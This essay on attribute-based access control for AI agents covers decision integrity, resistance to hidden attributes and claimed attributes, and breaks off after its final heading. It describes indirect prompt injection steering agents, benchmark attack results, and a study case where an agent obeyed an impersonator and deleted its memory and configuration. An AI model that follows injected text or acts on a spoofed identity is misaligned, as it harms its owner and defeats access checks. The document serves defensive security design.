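# Access control for AI agents whose inputs shape their authorization attributes

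## How attribute-based access control decides, and where an AI agent enters

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) is a method of deciding whether a computer system should carry out a request. Software compares facts about the requester, the thing requested and the circumstances with a rule written in advance, and permits or denies the request. A hospital, for instance, might let nurses open the records of patients in their own department. Each fact that such a rule tests is an authorization attribute. ABAC appeals to large organisations because one rule covers everybody. When a new nurse joins, the personnel office records her job and department, and nobody has to change the rule or the patient records.

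For most of ABAC's history, the requester was a person or an ordinary program. Now it may be an AI agent, software in which a language model chooses actions and other programs carry them out. An agent works from text, much of it written by strangers in emails, web pages and shared documents. If some of the facts that an access rule tests come from that text, whoever wrote it can influence what the agent is allowed to do.

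### Attributes and rules

The standard account of ABAC is the *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-162. It defines an attribute as a characteristic with a name and a value, such as role = nurse. Subject attributes describe the party making the request, such as its job, employer, security clearance or training. The subject is usually a human, but it can also be an autonomous service or other "non-person entity", as the guide calls it. Object attributes describe what the subject wants to use, such as a record's type, owner or classification. Environment conditions, such as the time of day or the current threat level, belong to neither the subject nor the object. These categories can overlap (the guide lists a user's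 location under both subject and environment), but for security an attribute's category matters less than who sets its value.

The remaining element is the action, such as read, write or delete. Hu and colleagues don't give actions their own attributes because, they argue, the only one would be "operation = read", which would be redundant. XACML, a standard language for writing access policies that their guide cites as consistent with ABAC, does include action attributes. This approach suits agents better because an agent's request to send money includes a recipient and an amount, and a sensible rule would test both.

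A rule is a Boolean function of these attributes, which is to say that it takes their values and returns true or false. More and Sural (2025), in *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, write a rule r as four parts ⟨SC, OC, EC, OP⟩: conditions on the subject, on the object and on the environment, and the set of operations that the rule covers. For a subject s, object o, environment e and operation a, the policy then gives

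permit(s, o, e, a) = true if and only if some rule r has a ∈ OPᵣ and SCᵣ(s) ∧ OCᵣ(o) ∧ ECᵣ(e)

where ∧ means "and". If no rule matches, the answer is deny. Their illustration is a university library in which science faculty may borrow journals during opening hours. A science lecturer who asks at noon gets the journal. A student who makes the same request doesn't, because no rule in the policy covers students borrowing journals.

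Role-based access control, the older and simpler scheme, gives each role a fixed set of permissions and grants access by role alone. ABAC treats the role as one attribute among many and decides each request when it arrives, so a rule can also depend on the ward, the time of day or recent training without a separate role for every combination.

The function takes values, and a value has the same effect wherever it came from. "Purpose = treatment" counts the same whether a hospital administrator entered it or the requester typed it a second ago. The guide also describes metaattributes, which are facts about an attribute, including how much confidence its source deserves and how fresh the value is. It notes that a policy can also test these, but someone has to write that test.

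### One request from start to finish

The guide gives the example of a nurse practitioner in a cardiology department who wants to view a folder of heart patients' records. When she clicks on the folder, the enforcement point, a component in front of the records, intercepts the request and holds it. It then sends the decision point a description of the request that identifies the user, the folder and the action, which here is "view".

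The decision point has the policy but still needs attribute values to evaluate it. These come from attribute sources, which the guide calls policy information points. A personnel directory supplies her job and department, the file system supplies the folder's record type, and a clock supplies the time if the rule needs it. The decision point then evaluates the rules, finds one that matches, and returns permit, and the enforcement point opens the folder. If a member of the non-medical support staff had clicked on the folder, the request would have gone through the same steps and been denied.

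The sources of attribute values may be spread over several departments and networks, so systems often fetch the values early and keep copies. Hu and colleagues point out that if someone's privileges have changed since the last refresh, the decision point keeps using the old ones until the next refresh.

In a scheme based on lists of names, the owner of a file puts people on the list, so trusting the system mostly means trusting the owner. Trusting an ABAC system means trusting the personnel office, the security office, whoever labels the records and whoever writes the policy. The guide therefore sets conditions on each source of attributes. People should not be able to alter their own clearance. A subject must not be able to change an object's attributes to manipulate the outcome. Environment values must be "tamper proof". The guide also suggests that some organizations might hide which rules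 apply to which objects, to make it harder for unauthorized people to work out which attributes to manipulate.

The concern that requesters could shape their own attributes predates AI agents, and the earlier solution was to keep requesters separate from the attribute sources. That works well enough when the requester is a nurse and the attributes come from a personnel directory. The separation is harder to maintain with an agent because of how agents run.

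### The agent loop

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes an agent as a client application. Like any other client, it sends requests to services, which must establish who is asking and what they may do. Unlike other clients, an agent uses a language model to select its requests at runtime.

The model only turns text into more text. The text it takes in at one time is its context window, which at first holds the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools, and the user prompt (what the user wants done). A tool is a function that the agent can call, often a wrapper around an existing service for sending email or querying a database. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments such as a patient number. An ordinary program around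 the model runs the call and adds the result to the context window as text. The model then processes the whole context window again to produce its next output. The hardest tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, take up to 18 calls.

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) puts an ABAC decision between the tool call and the program that executes it. If the call is permitted, it goes through unchanged. If it is denied, the enforcement point blocks it and returns the reason to the agent in the form of a tool result, so that the agent can try something else. This is a good place for a check because the model can act only through tool calls, and the code that blocks a call doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

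Two things about the requester have changed, though. The first is that the "subject" may now be an agent, which normally acts for someone, and the rule usually depends more on that person's role and duties than on the software. Hu and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that if a decision rests on a non-person entity's own credential, the system cannot attribute the request to the human behind it. South finds that the opposite problem is common today, with agents acting under the user's identity so that they cannot be distinguished from the user. His paper recommends explicit delegation, in which the service authenticates the agent and the person separately. NIST's 2026 work on agent identity addresses the same problem.

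The second change is how the user's wishes reach the system. South observes that a click or a menu selection is a clear and auditable grant of intent. An agent may instead receive a forwarded email thread with a one-line instruction on top, or a photograph of an invoice and a voice command, and has to infer what the user has authorized. It has to extract from prose the facts that a web form would have collected in labelled fields.

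### Prompt injection

Attackers can also use prose, through prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's input that makes the agent act against its user's or operator's wishes. The injection is direct when a user types something that overrides the system prompt, and indirect when the text is in material that the agent retrieves while working. Indirect injection is harder for access control to handle because the user is honest, the credentials are genuine and the attacker never logs in.

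The underlying problem is that the operator's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page all reach the same model as text in a single context window. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes language models as "lacking a formal way to distinguish instructions from data". A database, by contrast, keeps a query separate from its values. Developers do label the text in a context window. The test code in *SecPO* (2026), for example, puts trusted instructions and the user's task in one type of message and tool results in another. These labels indicate where text came from, but whether the model acts accordingly depends on its training, and nothing outside the model enforces the distinction.

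Most instructions in outside material aren't hostile, and an agent told to ignore them all would fail at some legitimate tasks. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a checkout page that tells visitors to log in first, which an agent must do to buy anything. Users also leave parts of a task unspecified, to be filled in from outside material. Of the 60 user tasks in Li and colleagues' test set, *AutoDojo* (2026) classes 18 as fully specified, 30 as leaving a parameter open, and 12 as leaving the action itself open.

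Much of the evidence on agent defences comes from two test sets, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking) and pairs them with attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The first release had 629 pairs, and the version that Ma and colleagues used has 949. AgentDyn, which Li and colleagues built on the same plan, has 60 longer tasks and 560 pairs across shopping, GitHub and daily life. All of its tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds, compared with 6 of the 97 in AgentDojo, and all include helpful instructions from third parties. For both test sets, researchers report attack success rate, which is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is achieved, and utility, which is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, with or without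 an attack under way. Either measure alone can be misleading. In AgentDyn, adding one commercial injection filter to an agent running on GPT-4o cut attack success from 37.8% to 0.85%, but it also cut utility without any attack from 53.3% to zero.

Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to follow the user over instructions in retrieved data, shows roughly how far training has got with the single-channel problem. Attacks succeeded against it in 1.9% of AgentDojo cases and 9.0% of AgentDyn cases, and it completed 55% of AgentDyn's tasks with no attack present. These results are respectable but still far from good enough to base a permission on. A lower attack success rate for a newer model should not be very reassuring either, because Li and colleagues concede that their attacks are weak against the latest models and suspect that many newer models have trained on the standard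 attack templates.

Both test sets also score outcomes by inspecting the state of the simulated accounts afterwards, so they can be used to test any defence, including guards that sit in front of tool execution like the one in *StepGuard* (2026). Therefore, a failed attack is little evidence about access control. The model may have ignored the injected text, or it may have followed it and had its request denied, and only the second case tests the rule and its attributes.

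### An invented clinic

A small example makes the attributes easier to follow. It is invented, and simpler than any real clinic. An agent helps nurses with their paperwork and has a tool for opening patient records. The policy has a single rule for that tool. The agent may open a record if the person it acts for is a nurse, that nurse is on shift, the record belongs to the nurse's clinic, the purpose is treatment, and the session has read no outside messages:

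permit = (role = nurse) ∧ (shift = on) ∧ (record's clinic = nurse's clinic) ∧ (purpose = treatment) ∧ (outside messages read = 0)

At 9:10 a.m., a nurse at the Northside clinic asks the agent to open the record of a patient who has come in for a dressing change. After lunch, she starts a new session and has the agent go through the shared inbox, where it opens one message from an outside address. She then asks the agent for the same record again.

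| Attribute | Value at 9.10 | Value after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the person the agent acts for | nurse | nurse |
| Shift status | on | on |
| Clinic that owns the record | Northside | Northside |
| Purpose | treatment | treatment |
| Outside messages read in the session | 0 | 1 |
| Decision | permit | deny |

In the morning all five conditions are true and the rule returns permit. In the afternoon the fifth is false, and because the rule joins its conditions with "and", one false condition makes it return deny. The result is the same even if the outside message was only a delivery notice from a bandage supplier, and the nurse will have to start a new session or open the record herself.

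One of the five values, the role, comes from the personnel office through a directory that the agent can't write to. The NIST guide was written with this case in mind.

Shift status comes from a roster that the ward manager keeps. If the clinic has also given the agent a scheduling tool so that nurses can ask it to swap their shifts, the agent can change a value that the rule will later test. Any text that steers the agent can then cause it to make such a change.

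The record's clinic is an object attribute, which the records system normally sets when staff create the record. Hu and colleagues mention that automated scanning tools may also assign object attributes. If the clinic uses such a tool to file incoming referral letters, the attribute's value may depend on how a letter's writer described it.

Purpose differs from the other attributes because no office keeps a register of why a nurse wants a particular record. The guide lists a subject's "current tasking" among the possible attributes, but says only that processes need to be developed to assess the quality of such data. The nurse could pick a purpose from a menu, or a second language model could infer it from the conversation. The simplest and, I would guess, most tempting design has the agent fill it in as an argument of the tool call. The value is then a word that a language model produced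 after processing everything in its context window.

The program that executes tool calls can count outside messages without involving the model, since every message passes through that program on the way in. If the clinic instead has the agent report what it has read, the count is least reliable in the situation it exists for, a session in which someone else's text has taken control of the agent.

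Even with good record-keeping, the first three values have another weakness. They are facts about the nurse and the record, so they stay true whoever is steering the agent. If the agent that opens an outside message already works for a nurse who is on shift, its sender doesn't need to forge a nurse's role. Without the fifth condition, the purpose is the only remaining check that could stop the message from leading the agent to any patient record at Northside. If the agent writes the purpose itself, the message can influence the decision, because different wording could turn a deny into a permit for the same nurse, record and rule.

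## What it means for an input to influence an authorization decision

A designer most needs to rule out influence that turns a deny into a permit, as an outside message could in the clinic. Outside text can also affect access in other ways, some harmless and some harmful for different reasons, and distinguishing them requires a little notation.

### A working definition

Let r be the request, such as "open record 311". Let t be the trusted input, which reaches the attribute sources from people and systems with authority over the decision, such as the personnel directory and the duty roster. Let u be the untrusted input, which someone without that authority could have written. The attribute sources turn t and u into attribute values, a(t, u), and the decision point applies the policy P to the request and those values. The result, P(r, a(t, u)), is permit or deny.

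A system has decision integrity if, for every r, t and u:

if P(r, a(t, u)) = permit, then P(r, a(t, nothing)) = permit

Here "nothing" means that no untrusted input arrived. So if the trusted input alone leads to a deny, adding untrusted input can't change it to a permit.

Decision integrity is a property of the policy and its attribute sources together. If the nurse picks the purpose from a menu that the agent can't operate, a message in the inbox can't affect the value. But if the agent fills in the purpose, and even one possible message would lead it to write "treatment" instead of "billing", the clinic has lost decision integrity even though the rule hasn't changed.

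The definition covers every possible u, so one successful wording breaks the property, and a low attack success rate doesn't establish it. Because a model may return different values for the same text on different runs, the cautious way to apply the definition is to count a permit with u if any run could produce it, and a permit without u only if every run would.

Decision integrity doesn't make a policy a good one. A policy that permits everything has it, because outside text has nothing left to gain.

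### Influence that only takes permissions away

The clinic's condition on outside messages also gives an outsider influence, but only to turn a permit into a deny, which decision integrity allows. The rule has the form B ∧ C, where B depends only on r and t, and C depends on u and is true when u is empty. If the rule returns permit with some u, B must be true. Without u, C is also true, so the rule still returns permit. The requests permitted after the agent reads outside text are therefore a subset of those permitted before. This holds however many conditions like C a designer adds.

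The outsider can still cause denials, because anyone with the clinic's email address can send a message that shuts the agent out of the records for the rest of any session in which the agent opens it. In a clinic, a record that won't open can do as much harm as one that leaks. Noninterference, a standard property in research on information flow, would rule out this sabotage because it requires the decision to be the same for every u. But it would also rule out the condition on outside messages, which is one of the few protections left once a message has taken control of the agent. Decision integrity allows some risk to availability so that a system can become stricter after reading outside text.

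### Robust authorization

The closest concept in the older literature is robust authorization, which *Flow-Limited Authorization* (Arden, Liu and Myers, 2015) defines for systems where no central authority decides who trusts whom. In this model, people, companies and computers are all "principals", and a principal can delegate to another, which may then act for it. Software decides whether to grant access by chaining delegations together. If Ann acts for Bob and Bob acts for the sales team, then Ann acts for the sales team.

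The main example is an insider attack. Acme lets its employees read its trade secrets, and Bob is an employee. A competitor, Rival, entices Bob to delegate to it. In earlier systems, Acme's own software could then derive that Rival acts for Bob, that Bob acts for Acme's employees, and that Rival may therefore read the secrets. The proof involves no forgery, but it relies on a delegation from Bob, whom Acme only partly trusts.

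Arden and colleagues attach a label to every delegation that records whose authority it rests on and who may learn of it. Each query carries a bound, and a proof may use only delegations whose labels satisfy it. Acme sets the bound at its own authority over its list of employees. Bob's delegation to Rival rests only on Bob's authority, so the proof fails. Under the robust authorization theorem, which the researchers checked with the proof assistant Coq, every delegation in a successful proof and every remote computer that helped find the proof is trustworthy enough for the bound. Adding or removing delegations that fall short of the bound therefore can't affect the answer.

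The phrase "adding or removing" makes this condition stricter than decision integrity, because it also stops low-integrity delegations from causing a denial. Robust authorization also covers secrecy. If a computer looks up Bob's delegations only when some secret is true, the lookup reveals the secret, so the model restricts such lookups. Decision integrity does not cover secrecy, so it would still hold if an agent learned from the wording of a refusal that a patient has a psychiatric record.

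For agents, the most important difference concerns who caused the request. Suppose Bob expects to lose his job and wants to copy Acme's client list into a file that Acme can't take away from him. Acme's software would have to approve a new label for the data. In this model, a query also carries a label for the circumstances in which it arose, and Bob's influence over the query lowers that label so far that the approval fails. The model applies this requirement to decisions about relabelling data but not to ordinary access checks. Decision integrity holds the request r fixed and so ignores who chose it. That is a serious omission for agents, since many of the attacker's goals in AgentDojo are requests.

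The two also start from different inputs. A delegation is a formal statement with a label, and the model assumes that honest computers label their queries correctly. An agent's attributes may come from a language model's reading of a page that several people wrote. In the later *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization*, Arden, Gollamudi and colleagues (2020) consider authorization decisions that depend on dynamic computation, and warn that a system's integrity may suffer if attackers can improperly influence it. With an agent, part of that computation may be a language model, and it is hard to tell which of its outputs depend on which sentences in its input.

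### Changing the request, the policy or the person

An attacker can change r, P or t without changing the attributes. Decision integrity may hold in all of these cases, and each needs a different remedy.

If the attacker changes r, the agent becomes a confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened to a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

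Every fact that the operating system tested was true. Hardy finds a problem with each obvious repair. The compiler couldn't reject every file outside the user's own directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Rejecting the billing file by name wasn't enough either, since the directory held other sensitive files and might gain more. He traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, with no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but some applications needed more than two sources. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen Boolean operators.

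His preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its use. Instead of typing a file name, the user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file. The user wouldn't have a capability for the billing file, so he couldn't pass one.

An agent that has read a hostile message is in much the same position as the compiler. Suppose the clinic fills in "treatment" by default and has no condition on outside messages. If the message prompts the agent to make a request, the same request would have been permitted without the message, so decision integrity holds, but the nurse would never have made that request. The clinic could limit the damage with stricter checks on the request, such as requiring that the patient has an appointment that day.

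Tampering with the policy changes P. Suppose the clinic keeps its rules in a file and the agent has a tool for editing files. A message that gets the agent to delete a condition hasn't influenced any attribute, and the new policy may well have decision integrity. But the edit was itself a request, so the clinic should have had a rule for it, and the definition applies to that rule too.

Someone who logs in with a nurse's stolen password gets the role, shift and clinic that the directory holds for that nurse. These values are correct for the account but don't describe the person using it. Better authentication addresses this problem but does little against indirect prompt injection, where the login is genuine.

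### Attributes that go missing

An attacker can gain by leaving information out, as well as by adding or changing it. Access control researchers noticed this well before AI agents existed, because requests often arrive incomplete. A certificate may have expired, a message may have been lost, or the requester may prefer not to disclose an address.

In *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006) call a policy language safe if an incomplete request is permitted only when the complete request would be. They prove that a core subset of XACML is unsafe, using a policy that denies doctors access to a log and permits everyone else. A request that mentions only the log is permitted, but the same request with "role = doctor" added is denied. The language treats a missing role as "not a doctor", though the role may be missing only because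 nobody looked it up.

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi write that requests in a safe language need only "tell no lies", while requests in an unsafe one must also tell "the whole truth". The second requirement is much harder, and software can fail to meet it by accident. They mention that overzealous optimization and coding errors can leave a relevant fact out of a request. Safety can also require more work. If a missing fact is treated as "unknown", the system may have to establish a long list of things that are not true of the requester before it can decide.

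Crampton and Morisset (2011) named the deliberate version "attribute hiding" and designed the policy language PTaCL with such attacks in mind. In PTaCL, a test for a particular employer can return "match", "no match" or "missing", which means that the request names no employer. When a test returns "missing", PTaCL evaluates the policy both as if the test had matched and as if it had not, and returns the set of decisions that might be right. A cautious system then permits the request only if "permit" is the only decision in the set.

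This handles a requester who hides an attribute altogether, provided the policy doesn't convert "missing" back into "no match". Hiding only some of an attribute's values is harder to detect. In their example, company A lets its staff see confidential files unless they also work for a direct competitor, B. The policy denies a request that lists both employers. If the requester removes B, the policy permits the request, and nothing looks missing because the request still lists an employer.

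Crampton and Morisset analyse this influence through monotonicity. A test is monotonic if removing information from a request either leaves the result unchanged or changes it to "missing". If all of a policy's tests are monotonic, removing information can only enlarge the set of possible decisions, and the cautious system treats a larger set as a deny. However, even the simple test "employer = B" is monotonic only if the attribute source returns either every employer or none. They concede that this condition may not hold where nobody has much control over the sources.

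They therefore add a weaker condition. It ranks the results as missing < no match < match and requires only that removing information never raises the result. Tests without negation satisfy it. If the policy also combines its parts without negation, a permit on a partial request guarantees a permit on the full one. *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems* (Crampton and Morisset, 2012) extends monotonicity from single tests to whole policies in any access-control model.

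### Four requests about nationality

That guarantee is what Griesmayer and Morisset (2013), in *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*, call resistance. Treat a request as a set of attribute name-value pairs. A policy p is resistant if, for any two requests q′ and q:

if q′ ⊆ q and p(q′) = {permit}, then p(q) = {permit}

In other words, nobody can get a permit by removing something from a request that would otherwise fail. Their example is a fictional organisation that Austria and France sponsor, in which nobody may review a document submitted by someone of their own nationality. For a document that an Austrian submitted, one policy, p₁, denies Austrians and permits everyone else, while another, p₂, permits the French and denies everyone else.

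| Nationalities in the request | p₁ | p₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | permit or deny | permit or deny |
| French | permit | permit |
| Austrian | deny | deny |
| French and Austrian | deny | permit |

A reviewer who is only French should get access, and does under both policies. One who is only Austrian gets a deny under both.

A reviewer with both French and Austrian nationality gets a deny from p₁. If she leaves out "Austrian", her request is identical to a French reviewer's and p₁ returns permit, so p₁ is not resistant. Her full request gets a permit from p₂. She keeps the permit if she leaves out "Austrian" but loses it if she leaves out "French". No removal ever helps, so p₂ is resistant.

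If the request gives no nationality, neither policy reaches a single answer, and the outcome depends on the enforcement point. Griesmayer and Morisset note that implementers may choose anything from denying every inconclusive result to permitting whenever permit is among the possible answers. The permissive choice would make even p₂ ineffective, because an Austrian could gain access by not stating a nationality. A proof of resistance is therefore useful only if the enforcement point handles inconclusive results cautiously.

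p₂ is also unsatisfactory because it lets a French-Austrian reviewer assess an Austrian's document, which the organisation wanted to prevent. It resists hiding because it already gives her the access she could have got from p₁ by hiding. Like decision integrity, resistance doesn't guarantee that a policy permits the right people.

Griesmayer and Morisset also built a tool, ATRAP, that searches for counterexamples to resistance. Testing every request is infeasible because the 193 members of the United Nations alone give 2¹⁹³ possible sets of nationalities. ATRAP treats all values that a policy doesn't mention as one value, which leaves four requests to examine for p₁. It also compares only requests that differ by a single pair, because if removing several pairs changes the decision to permit, removing them one at a time must include a step that makes that change. If ATRAP finds no counterexample,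 it tries to construct a formal proof of resistance.

Of 300 randomly generated policies, 252 were resistant. In a separate test of the proof search, ATRAP proved all 957 resistant policies in the simplest group but only 503 of 861 in a more complex one. The researchers warn that random policies are weak evidence of how many real ones are resistant. Search time grows exponentially with policy size, but the clinic's rule is small. It has five yes-or-no attributes, each tested once, so ATRAP's method needs at most 1,024 requests and 10,240 comparisons.

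### When the agent leaves out what it has read

Suppose the clinic had written its condition on outside messages as a prohibition: deny any request that contains "has read outside messages", and otherwise apply the other four conditions. After lunch, the full request contains that attribute, so the decision point denies it. If the agent assembles the request and omits the attribute, the decision point receives only the other four attributes (nurse, on shift, at Northside, and treatment as the purpose) and permits the request. The rule therefore isn't resistant, and a message that has taken control of the agent can exploit this by making the agent omit the attribute.

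The clinic's original wording is better because it requires the number of outside messages to be zero. A missing number isn't zero, so an agent that omits it is denied. The clinic still depends on the agent not to lie, because an agent that falsely reports zero gets the permit. A list of everything the agent has read would be weaker, because the agent could drop one item and leave the rest, like the reviewer with two nationalities.

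This case exposes a gap in the working definition of decision integrity. The nurse's request gets a permit both when there is no outside message and when there is a hostile message and a missing attribute, so the formula is satisfied even though the rule has failed. The condition is meant to stop a message from choosing r, but the formula holds r fixed and so does not cover that choice. Decision integrity therefore needs to be paired with resistance.

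A policy with both decision integrity and resistance must ignore any attribute that untrusted text can both insert and remove. Let q be what the trusted sources supply, and let x be an attribute that outside text can lead the agent either to include or to omit. Decision integrity requires that if q with x gets a permit, q alone does too. Resistance requires that if q alone gets a permit, q with x does too. Together, they mean that x makes no difference to the decision. An agent's own report that it has read something suspicious can still be a reason to stop it, but a restriction that has to hold against an attacker must depend on an attribute that the agent doesn't supply.

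### Rules that have to deny on presence

One objection is that some rules have to be prohibitions. A conflict-of-interest rule, for example, has to deny access when something is true of a person, such as having a second employer. Banning such rules to obtain resistance would mean accepting policies like p₂.

One way around this is to require proof of absence, so that the reviewer must present a certificate saying that she is not Austrian. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi doubt that this captures absence, since someone could conceivably hold both a positive and a negative certificate for the same attribute. A better solution is to keep the prohibition and have a trusted source supply the attribute directly to the decision point, so that the requester never handles the value and can't withhold it. The source must then return accurate and complete information, including every nationality or employer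 it has on record.

Whether the prohibition works depends on what the source can know. Company A's personnel office knows who works for A, but it may not know that one of those employees also consults for B. An honest source can still be incomplete, and the prohibition then fails silently.

What an agent has read is easier to establish than what a person does outside work. The program that executes the agent's tool calls can record what the agent reads and send the record directly to the decision point, so the agent cannot leave it out. A record that marks exposure to untrusted input is called an integrity label. The program's record is complete only if outside text cannot reach the agent any other way, such as through a summary that another agent wrote after reading an inbox.

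### A ticket that says "approved"

The definition is harder to apply when one document contains both trusted and untrusted parts. For example, a support agent is allowed to issue a refund only if the ticket is approved. Each ticket has an approval field, which the ticketing system sets when a manager presses a button, and a description, which the customer writes. On one ticket, the field is set to "pending", but the customer has written "approved" on the last line of the description.

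If the rule takes its value from the field, the decision is deny with or without the customer's line, so decision integrity holds. If the agent instead reads the whole ticket and reports whether it is approved, the line might turn the deny into a permit. Both systems could have the same rule, approved = yes, in their policy files, so an auditor who read only the policy would not see the difference.

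Testing could also miss it. Once a manager has pressed the button, the field and the description both contain "approved", and both systems return permit with or without the customer's line. The definition covers every t, so a tester has to include tickets on which the field and the text conflict.

Now suppose the manager herself typed "approved" in a comment from her phone but never pressed the button. A system that checks only the field will deny a refund she meant to allow. If the ticketing system reliably records who wrote each comment, her comment could count as trusted input, but something would still have to interpret it, because "not approved until finance has looked at it" also contains the word "approved". Making her press the button takes a few seconds, which seems worthwhile to avoid having a language model interpret her comments.

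The field can also depend on u. If an automation marks a ticket as approved whenever a comment contains the word "approved", the customer's text can change the field. Although the system sets the value, the definition counts it as influenced by u. The same applies to other metadata that an outsider can forge.

A customer may also persuade the manager to press the button, perhaps by claiming that a colleague has already agreed to the refund. Under the definition, her decision is still trusted input regardless of what persuaded her, because the button exists so that someone with authority can read what the customer wrote and make a judgement. If managers approve whatever they see, no access rule will detect the problem.

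Finally, the manager may have approved a $40 refund, but the customer's text may lead the agent to request $400. The approval is real and the field is accurate. Given a request for $400, the decision is permit with or without the customer's text, so decision integrity holds, but the company still loses $360. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy. To prevent it, the system has to store the amount and recipient with the approval, and the rule has to compare them with the request.

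## Attributes claimed in prompts and in agents' own reports

A claimed attribute is one whose value is supported only by what the user or the agent says. For example, a user may type "I am the account owner", or an agent may give "treatment" as its purpose. Developers also write descriptions of their tools and agents, such as "read-only". Most of these statements are true, and an agent that doubted everything its user said would be useless. But an access rule has to hold even when someone lies, so the decision point needs evidence that a liar couldn't also supply before it accepts the value.

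### "Says" and "controls"

In 1993, Martín Abadi, Michael Burrows, Butler Lampson and Gordon Plotkin published *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, a logic that separates a statement from the fact that somebody made it. If A is a person, program or computer and s is a statement, "A says s" records only that A made the statement. Nothing about s follows. To get from "A says s" to s, the decision point also needs "A controls s", which the logic defines like this:

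A controls s = if A says s, then s

A party controls only particular statements. A clinic's personnel office controls statements about who is a nurse, but it has no authority to say whether a patient has consented to surgery. Whoever runs the system decides which statements each party controls, and can make mistakes in doing so.

Designers can also make that decision without noticing. Suppose the clinic's rule checks whether the purpose is treatment, and takes the purpose from an argument that the agent fills in. The clinic has then adopted a policy of letting the agent control the purpose. This appears nowhere in the policy file, and the clinic's managers might well reject it if they saw it written out.

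A designer might reply that the agent is only passing on what the nurse wants. In the logic, that is a statement inside another statement:

agent says (nurse says (purpose = treatment))

Even if the nurse controls the purpose, the decision point can't establish it from the agent's report of her statement unless the agent controls "nurse says (purpose = treatment)". In other words, the clinic has to trust the agent to quote her accurately, and an agent that has followed instructions in a hostile message may attribute words to her that she never used. If she picks the purpose on a screen that the agent can't operate, or signs the statement herself, the decision point doesn't have to rely on the agent's quotation.

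The logic has another relation, "speaks for". If the agent speaks for the nurse, everything the agent says counts as something the nurse said. In practice, an agent that logs in with a person's password speaks for that person. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) calls such credential sharing widespread and mentions insurance companies whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters.

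### "I am the account owner"

When a customer tells a support agent that she owns an account, the software can usually identify the login or phone number that the message came from. This establishes only that the user of that login claims to own account 4417. The customer database is the authority on who owns the account, so her claim should not affect her access, whether or not the database links her login to the account.

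The same is true when the question is put in a form. *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has an example in which a tool's server requests a GitHub username and receives "octocat". This shows only what someone entered in the field. To check that the person can use the octocat account, the server would have to require them to log in to GitHub.

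*Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study by Natalie Shapira, Chris Wendler and colleagues, documents an agent that acted on a claimed identity. Twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts, file systems and access to the chat service Discord. Discord users can change their display names, but each account has a permanent user ID. One tester adopted the display name of an agent's owner. In a channel the two had already used, the agent detected the wrong ID and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and followed the tester's instructions to delete its memory and configuration files and reassign administrative access.

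This was a deliberate test on live agents and accounts. The correct ID was available in both channels, and a few lines of ordinary code comparing it with the owner's would have refused both times. The developers instead left the comparison to the model, which made it in only one of the two conversations.

A system can take a user's word on some matters, mainly what the user wants. A customer's request to cancel an order establishes that she wants it cancelled, but the system still has to check that the order is hers. The system can also accept an unverified statement that only narrows what the agent may do, such as "don't email anyone today", because the worst an impostor could do with it is cause a legitimate action to be denied.

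### The case against trusting an agent's stated purpose

A common short argument against basing authorization on an agent's claims is that strangers write part of what the model reads, so they can influence what it claims. The full argument needs four premises.

1. The model produces the claim from the contents of its context window.
2. Someone without authority over the decision wrote part of those contents.
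3. Some wording of that part would change the claim.
4. The policy permits the request with the changed claim and denies it otherwise.

An outsider can therefore turn a deny into a permit, so the system lacks decision integrity. This argument is valid only with a premise that the short version omits, which is that some wording of the outside text would change the claim. The premise would not hold for a model that always ignored instructions in outside text, and such a model could safely read inboxes. Whether one exists is an empirical question, and the evidence so far is discouraging. Attacks sometimes succeeded even against Meta SecAlign, which Meta trained to resist them. Those attacks aimed to cause actions, such as sending money, rather than false statements of purpose, but getting a model to write one wrong word in a field is presumably no harder.

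Each premise also suggests a fix. The clinic can have ordinary code set the claim instead of the model. For instance, every request from the appointment-preparation screen could carry the purpose "treatment", whatever the model writes. A second model that infers the purpose doesn't help, because its answer still comes from the context. The clinic can also keep outside text out of the session, but this is hard because nurses paste in emails and tool descriptions enter the context too. Or it can use the claim only to restrict access, so that "billing" hides the clinical notes and "treatment" grants no access beyond what the other conditions already permit.

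Some arguments that a model writes into a tool call determine what the tool does, while others are only claims. If an agent requests a $400 payment, the payment system will pay $400, so a rule that limits payments to $50 can safely test that number even if an attacker chose it. "Purpose = treatment" is a claim that could be false, because the records system opens the same record whether the field contains "treatment", "billing" or nothing. A designer can tell the two apart by checking whether changing the value would change what the tool does.

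The Model Context Protocol lets developers copy chosen arguments into the header of a web request, where a gateway can read them without opening the message. The specification's example is an argument that sets the region where a database query runs. A developer could copy a purpose field in the same way. It would then arrive among technical data that seems to come from the infrastructure, even though the model wrote it.

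### How often agents misstate their own work

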